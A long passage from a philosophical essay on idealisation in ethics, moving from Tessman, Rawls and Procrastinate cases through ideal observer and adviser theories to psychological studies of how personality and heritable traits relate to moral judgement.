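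Tessman's example is a woman who depends financially on an abusive man. The woman decides that staying with him is the best she can do, but by staying she fails to protect her child from him. Tessman thinks this may be a real moral failure that the mother can never fully repair. She objects to theorists who work out the least bad option and then call it right. She thinks we also need ideals that nobody can reach in present conditions, so that people can see that even the best available choice is not good enough.

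This extends the worry about idealisation from politics to morality in general, but it does not help critics who think that morality demands too much. They usually argue that morality should be less demanding once we describe people realistically. But Tessman's more realistic agent has duties that are impossible to fulfil, which conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can".

Tessman says she assumes, without argument, that there are real dilemmas. Someone who rejects that assumption can say the mother has reason to grieve but not to feel guilty, because she had a duty to protect her child only as far as she could. Hare thought it was useful for good people to feel guilty when they rightly break a principle. Tessman would say such guilt can also be accurate. Examples like Tessman's do not settle the matter, because both sides expect the mother to feel terrible.

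### Gases, pendulums and people

Ismael (2016), in *A Philosopher of Science Looks at Idealization in Political Theory*, defends Rawls's assumption that everyone complies by comparing it to idealisation in science, which nobody takes as a preference for the idealised case. Newton derived a simple law for an ideal pendulum, *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *T* is the time of one full swing, *L* the length of the cord and *g* the strength of gravity. He left out the weight of the cord and air resistance, which affect every real pendulum, because they would have obscured the effect of gravity. Similarly, Ismael thinks that Rawls left out noncompliance to show more clearly what justice is, and that this is only a division of labour. She does not suggest that the missing factors are unimportant. Overcoming friction is the main problem of mechanical engineering, but engineers still study frictionless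 machines first.

The ideal gas law shows when an idealisation is safe to use as well as instructive. It says that *PV* = *nRT*, where *P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *T* its temperature and *R* a constant. It treats molecules as taking up no space and having no effect on each other. Real gases break the law, sometimes significantly, as Ladyman, in *Idealization*, notes. But physicists know roughly when and by how much. Van der Waals's equation corrects the law with two numbers for each gas, *a* for the attraction between molecules and *b* for their size:

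(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.4%. If we squeeze the gas into half a litre, the ideal law gives about 50 bar and the corrected one about 40. An engineer can therefore use the simple law for the large container and knows not to use it for the small one.

The comparison with people would hold only if we knew how far they fall short of what a theory assumes and how much this changes what they should do. Small lapses would also have to make only a small difference, as they do in the large container. But a single dishonest person in a town of 1,000 can give everybody a reason to lock their doors.

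People would also have to behave in much the same way whichever theory a society adopted. But people react to rules, unlike gas molecules, which do not react to the gas law. A stricter tax code may produce more evasion, so nobody can measure noncompliance once and apply the same correction to every code. Rosenberg (2016) thinks Rawls's derivation of his principles lacks features that the ideal gas law has, and that justice is a moving target because reforms change the social relations that a theory is about.

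Finally, for Ismael's comparison to hold, one theory would have to cover both the ideal case and the real one. Newton's laws apply to a pendulum swinging in air, with extra terms for the other forces. But in a passage she quotes, Rawls says we must find out how the ideal conception of justice applies to unjust conditions, "if indeed it applies at all". Her comparison therefore supports using strict compliance to explain what Rawls means by justice, but it does not show that his conclusions are even roughly right for societies where many people do not comply.

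### Removing the idealisation

A reader can test a recommendation by removing the idealisation behind it and seeing whether the recommendation changes. Suppose that 1,000 people each earn £40,000, and that it would take £400,000 a year to save a group of strangers from hunger. If everyone complies, each owes £400, or 1% of their income. If only a fraction *c* of them comply and they still have to raise the whole sum, each must give £400/*c*. This comes to £421 when 95% comply, so the assumption of full compliance does little harm there. It comes to £800 when half comply, and £4,000 when only one in ten complies, which is the tenth of their income that Wanda and Colin are arguing about. The judgement that the strangers should not go hungry stays the same in every case.

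It is best to remove one idealisation at a time. If we stop assuming that Colin has perfect self-control, the amount he owes may stay the same, but he should have his employer deduct it instead of relying on a standing order. If we stop assuming a history without racism, we may have to drop the advice to ignore race, but neither change affects the condemnation of slavery.

When a recommendation changes, we still need a moral argument about what should replace it. The larger sums follow only if those who comply must make up for those who don't. Liam Murphy has argued that people need not do more than their fair share when others do less. On his view, Wanda still owes £400 when nine people in ten give nothing, even though the strangers then receive only a tenth of what they need.

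## Whether people should do what an ideal agent would do

Other people's failure to give may change what Wanda owes. Her own failings can also change what she should do, sometimes so much that it would be wrong for her to act as a better person would. Michael Smith gives the example, adapted from Gary Watson, of a squash player who has just lost badly (Tubert, *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, 2016). In her humiliation and fury, she wants to hit the winner in the face with her racquet. A calm player would walk over and shake hands. But if this player walked over, she could not resist hitting her opponent, so she should leave the court and calm down.

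The calm player does nothing wrong by shaking hands, but doing the same is a bad idea for someone who can't shake hands without becoming violent. Critics of moral systems can use this example to argue that if a theory tells people to do whatever a perfect agent would do, some of them will do harm by obeying it.

### Why getting closer to an ideal can make things worse

Economists call this the problem of the second best. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best possible outcome, meeting all the others is generally not the best it can do. Suppose a chemical firm with no competitors pollutes a river, and the government cannot stop the pollution. The firm keeps its prices high by producing less than competing firms would. If the government broke it up, the market would be closer to the ideal in one respect, but the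 new firms would produce more chemicals and more pollution, and people might be worse off overall.

The same thing can happen with giving. Suppose Wanda keeps £4,000 in the bank and gives it away whenever she hears of an emergency, and that money given this way does a quarter more good. Her £4,000 then does as much good as £5,000 given in the ordinary way. If Colin copied her, he would probably spend most of the money on himself and give away, say, £400, which would do as much good as £500. He would do eight times as much good by having his employer deduct £4,000 from his pay for charity, although that is less like what Wanda does.

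Colin can still copy Wanda in other ways. If she checks that a charity is honest before she gives, he should too, because the check is just as useful to a cold donor. He needs to know whether the value of what she does depends on a trait he lacks.

### Professor Procrastinate

The squash player cannot control herself. It is harder to say what people should do when they could act well later but probably won't. Holly Smith devised the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a version of it famous in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6 because someone else will write an adequate review, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but if he accepts, the chance that he will is only 0.2.

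The expected value of accepting is therefore 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, compared with 6 for declining. Accepting would have a higher expected value only if the probability of his writing the review were above 0.6.

Actualism is the view that what a person ought to do now depends on what would actually happen if she did it, including what she herself would do later. An actualist therefore tells Procrastinate to decline. Possibilism is the view that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts she can perform over the rest of her life. The best series for Procrastinate is to accept and then write, so a possibilist tells him to accept, however unlikely he is to write. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), the two sides can agree about everything he is able to do. They disagree about which of his abilities bear on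 what he ought to do. Estlund and Wiens could therefore settle their dispute about ability without settling the one between actualists and possibilists.

Most philosophers who discuss the case assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do if he accepted. If there are only probabilities, an actualist can compare expected values, as above. *Probabilism* develops an alternative to actualism and possibilism for people who think that free choice requires an open future.

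The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst possible outcome. Suppose that an unwritten review would ruin a young author's career, so that accepting and not writing is worth −100 instead of 0. The expected value of Procrastinate's accepting falls to −78, but under possibilism he should still accept. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write the review. This is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because the conditional duty is the one he needs to know about when he decides how to answer the editor.

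A related objection is that a friend who knows Procrastinate well should advise him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that the friend should give this advice but denies that it would be true. He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what people tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but he still ought to turn right.

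The main objection to actualism is that it excuses people too easily. A diligent professor with the same abilities would have to accept the invitation, while Procrastinate escapes the duty because he is lazy. Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, points out that you may be able to refute the claim that you ought to save a drowning child by saying "I can't", but not by saying "I'm not going to". Actualism can even imply that someone ought to do something terrible. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

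Jackson and Pargetter accept part of each view. They say that Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and also ought to decline, because these are answers to questions about different sets of options. He cannot do both, but he would do nothing wrong if he accepted and wrote, because it would then no longer be true that accepting leads to an unwritten review, and he would have had no duty to decline. This solution requires them to give up the natural principle that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It also leaves Procrastinate with two instructions and no guidance on which to follow.

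Holly Smith came to think that what matters is how much control a person has now over what she does later. If firmly resolving today to write the review would lead Procrastinate to write it, he has no excuse for declining. If no resolution he could make today would affect what he does next month, he should treat his future laziness as a fact he cannot change. This view deals with most ordinary cases, but it is little help with a murderer who would kill tomorrow whatever he resolved today.

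Travis Timmerman defends a hybrid view that includes a practical "ought", which takes a person's failings into account. In this sense, it may be that she ought to do something wrong now so that she doesn't do something worse later. I think some separation of this kind is right, since we need to know both what Procrastinate should tell the editor and whether he has anything to be ashamed of. He should decline, and he should be ashamed that his failings make this necessary.

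He may also have the better option of accepting and asking a colleague to pester him every day. If this raised the chance of his writing the review to 0.8, the expected value of accepting would rise to 8. An actualist should then tell him to do both, though a diligent professor would have no reason to ask for the pestering.

Possibilism has trouble with self-improvement of this kind. The Encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give much more to the poor. Andy could give to charity tomorrow in either case, and the results would be equally good, so possibilism permits either. But he will actually give only if he reads Singer. If he plays games tonight, he will spend tomorrow's money on more games. Actualism therefore tells him to read.

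### The liar's notebook

Virtue ethics, which explains right action through good character, seems especially vulnerable to this problem. Rosalind Hursthouse defines a right act as one that a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Robert Johnson objected in "Virtue and Right" (2003) with the example of a habitual liar who wants to reform. She writes down her lies to give herself an incentive to stop. This seems a good thing for her to do, but a fully virtuous person would have no lies to write down. Nieswandt and Hlobil (2018), in *Virtues for the Imperfect*, summarise the objection roughly as follows:

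1. Some acts are right for imperfect people although a fully virtuous person would never do them.
2. If Hursthouse's definition is true, a fully virtuous person would do any right act in some circumstances.
3. So the definition is false.

Many other acts fit the first premise. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he couldn't resist the Sirens' song, and a shopper with a sweet tooth might avoid the ice-cream aisle. A virtuous person would not need to do either.

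In *Four Solutions to the Alleged Incompleteness of Virtue Ethics*, McAleer reads Johnson as showing that the definition is incomplete because it leaves out some moral requirements, as a system of logic might fail to yield some truths. This may understate the problem. If the squash player's circumstances include her fury, no virtuous person could be in them, so the definition gives her no guidance. If they don't include it, the definition implies that she should shake hands.

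One of McAleer's solutions is to call an act wrong if a vicious person would do it. Nieswandt and Hlobil object to this kind of proposal, arguing that nobody could have every vice because a person cannot be both cowardly and rash about the same thing at the same time. Another solution McAleer offers is that the liar's exercise is wrong but still good to do, which seems an odd thing to tell someone who is trying to become honest.

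Tiberius, in *How to Think About Virtue and Right*, proposes defining right action by a virtuous person's reasons instead of her acts. The liar could then write down her lies because honesty matters, a reason a virtuous person would recognise, and this explains why doing so is admirable. But a virtuous person's reasons do not include any lies of her own, so we would have to look at the liar's habits to find out whether the liar should keep a notebook or do something else.

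Nieswandt and Hlobil try to keep the virtuous person's acts in the definition. They think that she has dispositions she never displays, including a disposition to reform herself if she ever became a liar. They therefore propose starting with someone who is virtuous now and asking what she would do in the liar's position, where she might no longer be virtuous. This is ingenious, but someone who lost her honesty might also lose her wish to get it back. To rule this out, they have to say which dispositions a virtuous person would keep as she got worse. They appeal to the patterns of practical reasoning that people must have for a society to flourish, so their answer depends mostly on their account of flourishing.

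### From model to adviser

A simpler solution is to ask what a perfect person would want an imperfect person to do, rather than what she would do herself. A perfectly honest friend would have no lies of her own to record, but she could sensibly advise a liar to keep a record of his.

Roderick Firth had already treated the ideal agent as a spectator who judges acts in "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" (1952). On this kind of view, an act is right if and only if an ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows all the facts, imagines them vividly, is impartial and consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. She can approve of the liar's notebook even though she would not need one herself. Hare's archangel is a similar figure. The theory gives feeling a central place in ethics, because the observer's reaction makes an act right. But Firth's description does not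 settle how sympathetic a normal observer is. An observer as warm as Wanda and another as cold as Colin might know the same facts and still react differently.

Peter Railton replaced the single observer with a separate adviser for each person. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton thinks that what is good for Lonnie depends on what this improved self would want the actual Lonnie to want, not on what the improved self, who isn't ill, would drink.

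Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, applies the same idea to reasons in general. On what he calls the example model, people have reason to do what their ideal selves would do in ideal circumstances. He prefers the advice model, on which they have reason to do what their ideal selves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. The squash player's ideal self knows about her anger and would want her to leave the court.

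The advice model also explains why people have reason to learn things. Colin, for example, has a reason to find out which charities are honest. An ideal Colin would already know, so he would not want to find out himself, but he would want the actual Colin to do so.

An adviser who takes people's failings into account must decide which failings to treat as fixed, which revives the problem of Professor Procrastinate. She will want him to decline the review if she assumes that he won't write it, but to accept and write it if she considers only what he is able to do. The advice model therefore does not settle whether actualism or possibilism is correct. Its defenders must also distinguish what the adviser wants from what she would say, because the perfect adviser of Feldman's contrary child would tell him to turn left when she wanted him to turn right.

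Tubert suggests which desires the adviser should treat as fixed. Some desires depend on others. For example, I may want to take the number 5 bus because I want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If that belief is false, the adviser can ignore my desire to take the bus. But if I simply want to be at the beach, no mistake in reasoning explains that desire, so she has to accept it. Tubert also says the adviser should consider what the person is capable of doing.

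On this version, Colin's adviser would probably have to accept his coldness, since it does not rest on any false belief about the poor. Unless Colin cares about something else that giving would serve, she may have no basis for advising him to give. Smith tries to avoid this result by claiming that people with fully rational desires would all want the same things, so Colin's adviser and Wanda's would agree about whether Colin should give. He thinks the desires of our ideal selves would otherwise be too arbitrary to justify anything.

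Smith accepts that rational desires might not converge, and holds that if they didn't, there would be no reasons at all. Overton (1996) doubts that they would converge, because many different sets of desires could be equally unified, and because people may see no point in making all their desires systematic. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants the adviser to tell Colin to give. Even if Wanda and Colin both reasoned perfectly, they might end up caring about different things because they started out that way.

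### Why idealise at all?

Other critics doubt that a fully informed adviser is possible. Baker's *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* summarises an objection from David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995). A fully informed person would have to know what every kind of life is like, including what it is like to be surprised or to have an experience for the first time. But nobody can be surprised by what she already knows, and someone who had lived a hundred lives would not experience a sheltered life the way a person who knew no other would. Perhaps she could forget everything between lives and recover all her memories at the end. But we would have to choose the order in which she recovered them, and that order might affect her preferences.

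Rosati also objected that such an adviser might be too unlike the person she advises. If I would want something because my mind had changed in ways I can hardly imagine, it is unclear why that should matter to me now. This worry is strongest for the most extreme idealisations. It is weaker for Lonnie's adviser, who needs only a little medical knowledge, which Lonnie would presumably be glad to have.

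In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies improving the adviser. He challenges the view that facts about our reasons or our good depend on our own reactions. Sobel, in "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009), explains Enoch's comparison with a watch. People put fresh batteries in a watch so that it shows the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they would have no such reason to change the batteries. Similarly, it makes sense to give Colin's adviser more information if there is already a fact about what Colin should do and the information will help her find it. If her wishes create that fact, we need some other reason for improving her.

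Enoch thinks this leaves his opponents with a dilemma. They have an obvious reason to rely on people's actual desires, but these often give the wrong answer, as with the man who wants to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. Idealised desires give better answers, but the natural explanation is that they track facts that do not depend on anyone's desires. Enoch allows that his argument has less force against someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value.

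Although Sobel had doubted that anyone could be fully informed, he thinks some idealisation is easy to justify, at least in an account of what is good for a person. Information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. Sobel compares this with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester would have her clean her palate between flavours and vary the order, to find out how she responds to the ice cream itself and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste. The tester need not think that one flavour is best for everyone. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

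Sobel's answer seems to me to justify giving an adviser more information, but not changing her temperament. Telling Colin's adviser exactly what hunger is like would improve her view of his options. To justify also making her as warm as Wanda, we would need a reason to think that warm people judge these matters better. Some theories seem to require changes of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists proposals that range from full information to "cognitive psychotherapy" and ideal virtue. An ideally virtuous adviser would tell Colin to help, but only because the theory already assumes that helping is good.

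*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) describes another attraction of idealisation. If whatever Colin now disapproves of is wrong for him, he can never be mistaken about morality and has nothing to learn about it. An ideal self gives him a standard he can fall short of. But a reader of that essay argued that if Colin's ideal self disapproves of keeping the £4,000, that self presumably has reasons, and these seem to be what makes keeping it wrong. We could then use ideal advisers to look for moral truths without supposing that their opinions create those truths.

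### Whether anyone can know what an ideal observer thinks

Critics often say that ordinary people cannot know how an all-knowing observer would react. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we do not have to see things as the observer does to predict her reactions. Biologists can predict what a bat will do without navigating by echoes themselves. Ideal observer theory is also a criterion of rightness, not a decision procedure, so people may use whatever methods work, such as talking to others who will notice their prejudices.

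Some of these critics seem to want certainty, which Kawall thinks is too much to ask. People can know things without being certain of them or knowing that they know them. We can be fairly confident that an ideal observer would condemn torture. She might conceivably approve of a white lie only when the weather is right on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but nobody has given us a reason to take that possibility seriously.

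This reply works well for torture but helps less with Colin's £4,000. We can't check our predictions about an ideal observer by watching one, as we can with bats. When well-informed people disagree about how much to give, each can claim that the observer would agree with them. But as Kawall says, other theories have hard cases too. Utilitarians often cannot tell which act will have the best results, and Kantians can struggle to decide which principles everyone could adopt.

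Baker has a more surprising objection, which is that nobody could be both perfectly rational and all-knowing. In outline:

1. If someone is already certain that she will do something, and her certainty does not come from her own deliberation, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to do it.
2. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about some of her acts.
3. An all-knowing agent would be certain, in this way, about everything she will ever do.
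4. So no agent can be both perfectly rational and all-knowing.

The first step is compatible with people knowing what they will do because they have decided to do it. The problem arises when they know it from another source, such as a brain scan or an oracle that never errs. A writer may know from experience that she will miss her deadline and still have a reason to think about what to do, because this time might be different, but an all-knowing agent could not have that doubt.

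The obvious reply is that the adviser needs to know only the relevant facts, which don't include what she herself will do. Baker answers that a theory meant to explain all our reasons cannot use the idea of a relevant fact without arguing in a circle, because relevant facts are the ones that bear on what we have reason to do. This seems right, but Baker is arguing against theories with that aim, such as Smith's. He leaves open whether a version of his argument would work against narrower theories, such as Firth's account of moral obligation or Railton's account of a person's good. Firth's observer may avoid this problem, since she only has to react to what other people do.

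### What is left of the complaint

Ideal agents are useless to us as models, at least when their acts depend on traits we lack. The complaint that they are useless is much less convincing when they serve as advisers, because an adviser can take our failings into account. But the advice is useful mostly because the adviser knows the person. Anyone who knew about the squash player's temper could tell her to leave the court, and anyone who had seen Colin's bank statements would know that he shouldn't rely on a standing order.

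People can also use an ideal without imagining anyone perfect. The squash player could ask what she would want if she were not angry. She may be too angry to ask this straight after losing, so she should ask it before the match and decide to leave the court at once if she loses badly. She only needs to have been calm before and to remember what it was like, not to know everything or imagine every possible life.

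Colin has a harder task, because he has always been cold. He can ask what he would do if he knew more about the strangers, and then learn about them. He can probably also guess what he would do if he cared about them as Wanda does, but he still needs a reason to think that her answer is better than his own.

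## Evidence on whether temperament changes moral judgement

Wanda and Colin have heard the same case for giving but may still disagree about it. James would attribute much of this disagreement to temperament. Psychologists have tested related claims by measuring people's traits and asking them moral questions. Nearly all of these studies measure adults' personality traits, so they provide only indirect evidence about temperament. In most of them, the moral questions are about killing rather than giving.

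### What the trolley problem leaves unclear

The usual questions are sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one. In the switch version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call it a utilitarian answer to sacrifice the one and a deontological answer to refuse. (Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.)

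In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported that people tended to give more utilitarian answers if they had more psychopathic traits, were more Machiavellian or found life less meaningful, according to *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments* (Park, Shin and colleagues, 2023). These traits were measured by questionnaire in ordinary people, not diagnosed. The result still looks bad for utilitarianism, because it suggests that the theory appeals to cold people.

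Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, argue that such dilemmas cannot support this conclusion. If Colin says he would push the man, he may care a lot about the five or very little about killing the one. A refusal is ambiguous too, because in the standard versions refusing also means doing nothing. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill and someone who just dislikes interfering will give the same answer.

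These two people would act differently if the story changed slightly. Suppose the man is about to fall in front of the trolley, where his body would stop it, and you could grab his arm. Someone who puts the duty to protect him first will grab it, though five others will then die, while someone who dislikes interfering will let him fall.

The wording of a dilemma can also affect people's answers. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) revised 46 dilemmas that other researchers had used without validating them. In one, an inspector suspects that a nuclear plant has broken safety rules and must then decide whether to sacrifice the plant's foreman to prevent a disaster. People may find this easier than sacrificing a stranger because they blame the foreman. Earlier research had found that people are more willing to act when a question is worded in terms of saving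 people than when it is worded in terms of killing them.

### How the CNI model separates three tendencies

Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model to deal with the two ambiguities. It estimates how far a person's answers follow consequences (C), follow moral norms (N), and reflect a preference for inaction regardless of either (I).

To do this, the researchers write four versions of each story. In one set, you run a hospital in a developing country where a foreign volunteer has caught a rare virus. In two versions, the only drug that would stop the virus from spreading would kill her. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. Each pair has one version where the virus is deadly to children and old people and one where it causes only stomach cramps. The four versions therefore cover every combination of whether the norm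 forbids or requires you to act and whether acting does more good than harm.

C is the probability that a person's answer follows the consequences. If it does not, N is the probability that it follows the norm. If it follows neither, I is the probability that she chooses to do nothing. Take the version in which the drug would kill the volunteer but stop a deadly virus. The consequences favour giving it, so there are two ways to end up refusing. She may follow the norm against killing, or she may follow neither consideration and prefer inaction:

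P(refuse) = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I

If Wanda has a C of 0.25, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.5, her chance of refusing is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625, or about 56%.

Now suppose Colin ignores consequences (C = 0), rarely follows norms (N = 0.125), and is otherwise as likely to act as not (I = 0.5). His chance of refusing is 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.5, which is also 0.5625. The table gives each person's chance of doing nothing in all four versions.

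| Version of the story | Wanda | Colin |
|---|---|---|
| Give the fatal drug to stop a deadly virus | 56% | 56% |
| Give the fatal drug to stop stomach cramps | 81% | 56% |
| Send her home, risking stomach cramps in others | 19% | 44% |
| Send her home, risking deaths | 44% | 44% |

Wanda and Colin differ only where the consequences and the norm support the same choice. The usual trolley problems resemble the case of the fatal drug and the deadly virus, so they would not reveal a difference between Wanda and Colin.

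C and N are fairly stable in practice. When American online workers took the test twice, a month apart, the correlations between their two scores were 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, though only 0.41 for I. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other.)

Gawronski and Ng are defending their own model, which others have criticised. Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin objected that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option has better consequences or breaks a norm. Gawronski's side replies that the model is meant to describe patterns in people's answers, not what they were thinking. This is a fair defence, but it limits what we can infer from the scores. Someone who doubts that the drug would work may refuse to give it because she cares about consequences, yet her refusal would lower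 her C score.

The order of the steps is also arbitrary. If we put norms before consequences, the same three numbers give Wanda a 69% chance of refusing the fatal drug instead of 56%. The numbers therefore have meaning only for the chosen order, although Gawronski and his colleagues found that their original results still held when they reversed C and N.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, add that researchers did not originally design models of this kind to measure differences between individuals. Using them this way requires many dilemmas, and the scores correlate only weakly and inconsistently with established questionnaires. Their own scale asks people, just after a decision, how far they relied on rules, consequences, intuition and deliberation. They found that relying more on rules did not mean relying less on consequences, and the same was true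 of intuition and deliberation. This supports measuring C and N separately, though the scale depends on people knowing how they reached their decisions.

### Personality and moral judgement

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. Several compared the model's scores with the Big Five, the standard broad personality traits in psychology: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

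In a study of 195 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, more agreeable people followed norms more closely and more extraverted people were more sensitive to consequences. More open people scored higher on sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for inaction. The researchers found the same links among 240 workers on the same site, in a study whose plan they had registered in advance. In another preregistered study, of 250 American undergraduates, they found only the link between agreeableness and norms.

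Gawronski and Ng think the undergraduate study failed because the students varied less on several of the measures and their CNI scores were less reliable. That is plausible, since correlations are harder to find among people who are similar. But careless answers could also have created some of the links among the online workers. A person who clicks at random will have C and N scores close to zero, and may also get a misleading personality score. The link with agreeableness is the best supported of these results because it appeared in all three samples. It also fits a finding by Luke Smillie and colleagues, cited by Park and colleagues, that the politeness side of agreeableness is associated with deontological answers.

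Other studies used a six-trait scheme that adds honesty-humility to the list. In two German studies with 142 and 249 participants, people who scored higher on this trait followed norms more closely, and two American studies found the same. The American participants also predicted 70 coin tosses and could lie about how many they had got right. Those who followed norms less closely in the dilemmas were more likely to cheat, whether the money went to themselves or to charity, so the dilemma scores were related to actual behaviour.

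Excluding the study of undergraduates, the significant correlations with personality traits ranged in size from 0.18 to 0.46, so a trait accounted for between 3% and 21% of the variation in a score. These figures probably overstate the relationship a little, since the excluded study mostly failed to find significant correlations. They are still larger than the correlations of 0.12 and 0.13 between political views and sensitivity to consequences.

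The measures closest to temperament did worse. Four studies, with 723 participants in total, included scales for behavioural activation and behavioural inhibition, roughly how readily a person pursues rewards and holds back from threats. Neither scale had a repeatable link with C, N or I, though one might expect inhibited people to prefer inaction.

Across the available studies, more reflective thinking went with slightly greater sensitivity to both consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and norms (0.12). Both correlations are small, but they give no support to the idea that thinking hard makes people replace rules with calculation, as the critic's picture of utilitarianism as a theory for reasoning machines suggests.

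### Psychopathic traits and impartial concern

The CNI studies also change how we should interpret Bartels and Pizarro's result. Gawronski and Ng combined the available evidence and found that people with more psychopathic traits were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45), less inclined to inaction (−0.16) and slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15). So they seem to agree to push the man because they object less to pushing him, not because they care more about the five.

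A study of 443 Americans suggests that the link between psychopathic traits and following norms less closely is mostly due to callousness, lack of remorse, lying and manipulation, and less to impulsiveness and delinquency. Another study asked some participants what they found acceptable and others what society would find acceptable. In both groups, people with more psychopathic traits gave answers that followed norms less closely, so they may partly misjudge what other people think as well as having different standards.

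Guy Kahane and colleagues had a different objection to using trolley problems to study utilitarianism. They pointed out that utilitarians hold two views, and that a person can hold one without the other. The first is that it can be right to harm some people for the sake of a greater good, and the second is that everyone's well-being matters equally, including that of distant strangers. In 2018 they published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures the two separately, as instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. Park and colleagues report that in this work, people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept harm. People with more empathic concern (sympathy for others in trouble) were less willing to accept it, but had more impartial concern. Colin might therefore be the better utilitarian when measured on instrumental harm, though Wanda almost certainly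 would be on impartial beneficence.

Park and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 339 Korean students, of whom 227 were studying medicine or dentistry. The students also judged three dilemmas, including one in which a parent can save a group hiding from enemy soldiers only by smothering a crying baby. When judging as observers, students who accepted harm more readily were more likely to approve of the killing. The correlation was 0.41 among the healthcare students and 0.20 among the rest. Impartial concern was almost uncorrelated with approval among the healthcare students (0.01) and had a slightly negative correlation among the others (−0.17).

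The researchers then asked the students to imagine being one of the people who would be saved. Among students outside healthcare, the correlation between impartial concern and approval fell to −0.32. This makes sense if impartial people are wary of sacrificing someone else for their own benefit.

Gawronski and Ng are less convinced by Kahane's distinction. Across six studies, neither part of the questionnaire predicted sensitivity to consequences, and people with more impartial concern were slightly less inclined to inaction (a correlation of −0.14). They conclude that impartial concern does affect answers to dilemmas, and that people who say they care about the greater good do not necessarily choose it.

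These results seem to support Kahane's view more than they weaken it. Accepting harm was strongly linked with ignoring norms (−0.44) and had no reliable link with producing better results, which is close to what he suspected. It is also unsurprising that impartial concern does not predict C, because someone can think she should give to strangers without thinking that a hospital director should kill a volunteer.

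The most relevant result for Wanda and Colin is a correlation that Park's study hardly discusses. Students with more empathic concern tended to have more impartial concern, with a correlation of 0.28 in the healthcare group and 0.24 in the other. Suppose the true correlation is 0.25, scores are normally distributed, and Wanda's empathic concern is one standard deviation above average and Colin's one below. Wanda would then have about a 64% chance of scoring higher than Colin on impartial concern. That is a real difference, but many cold people would still care more about strangers, as a matter of principle, than many warm people. The estimate is rough because students rated themselves on both traits and the scale for impartial concern was not very reliable in this sample.

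### What a twin study can show

Heredity influences temperament, so twin studies may seem to get closer to temperament than personality questionnaires do. In *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, Eftedal, Kleppestø and colleagues (2022) studied 610 pairs of Norwegian twins with an average age of 65. The twins answered eight questions about how they react to injustice when they are its victim, see it happen to others, benefit from it or commit it.

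Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If only a common upbringing made twins alike, both kinds would be equally alike. For sensitivity to being a victim, the correlation was 0.35 between identical twins and 0.17 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a simple estimate of heritability, 2 × (0.35 − 0.17) = 0.36, which means that genetic differences account for about 36% of the variation in people's answers.

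The researchers used a more elaborate model to look for tendencies behind the answers and found two, which they call principled and opportunistic justice sensitivity. People high in principled justice sensitivity react more strongly to all four kinds of injustice. People high in opportunistic justice sensitivity notice when others wrong them but are less troubled when they themselves do wrong. The estimated heritability was 45% for the principled tendency and 69% for the opportunistic one.

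These percentages apply to differences within a population, not to any individual. If Colin is highly opportunistic, we cannot conclude that 69% of his opportunism comes from his genes. The percentages also do not mean that the traits are fixed. Height is highly heritable, but whole populations grow taller when they eat better. Likewise, if every school in Norway taught children to notice their own unfairness, everyone might become less opportunistic while the heritability stayed the same.

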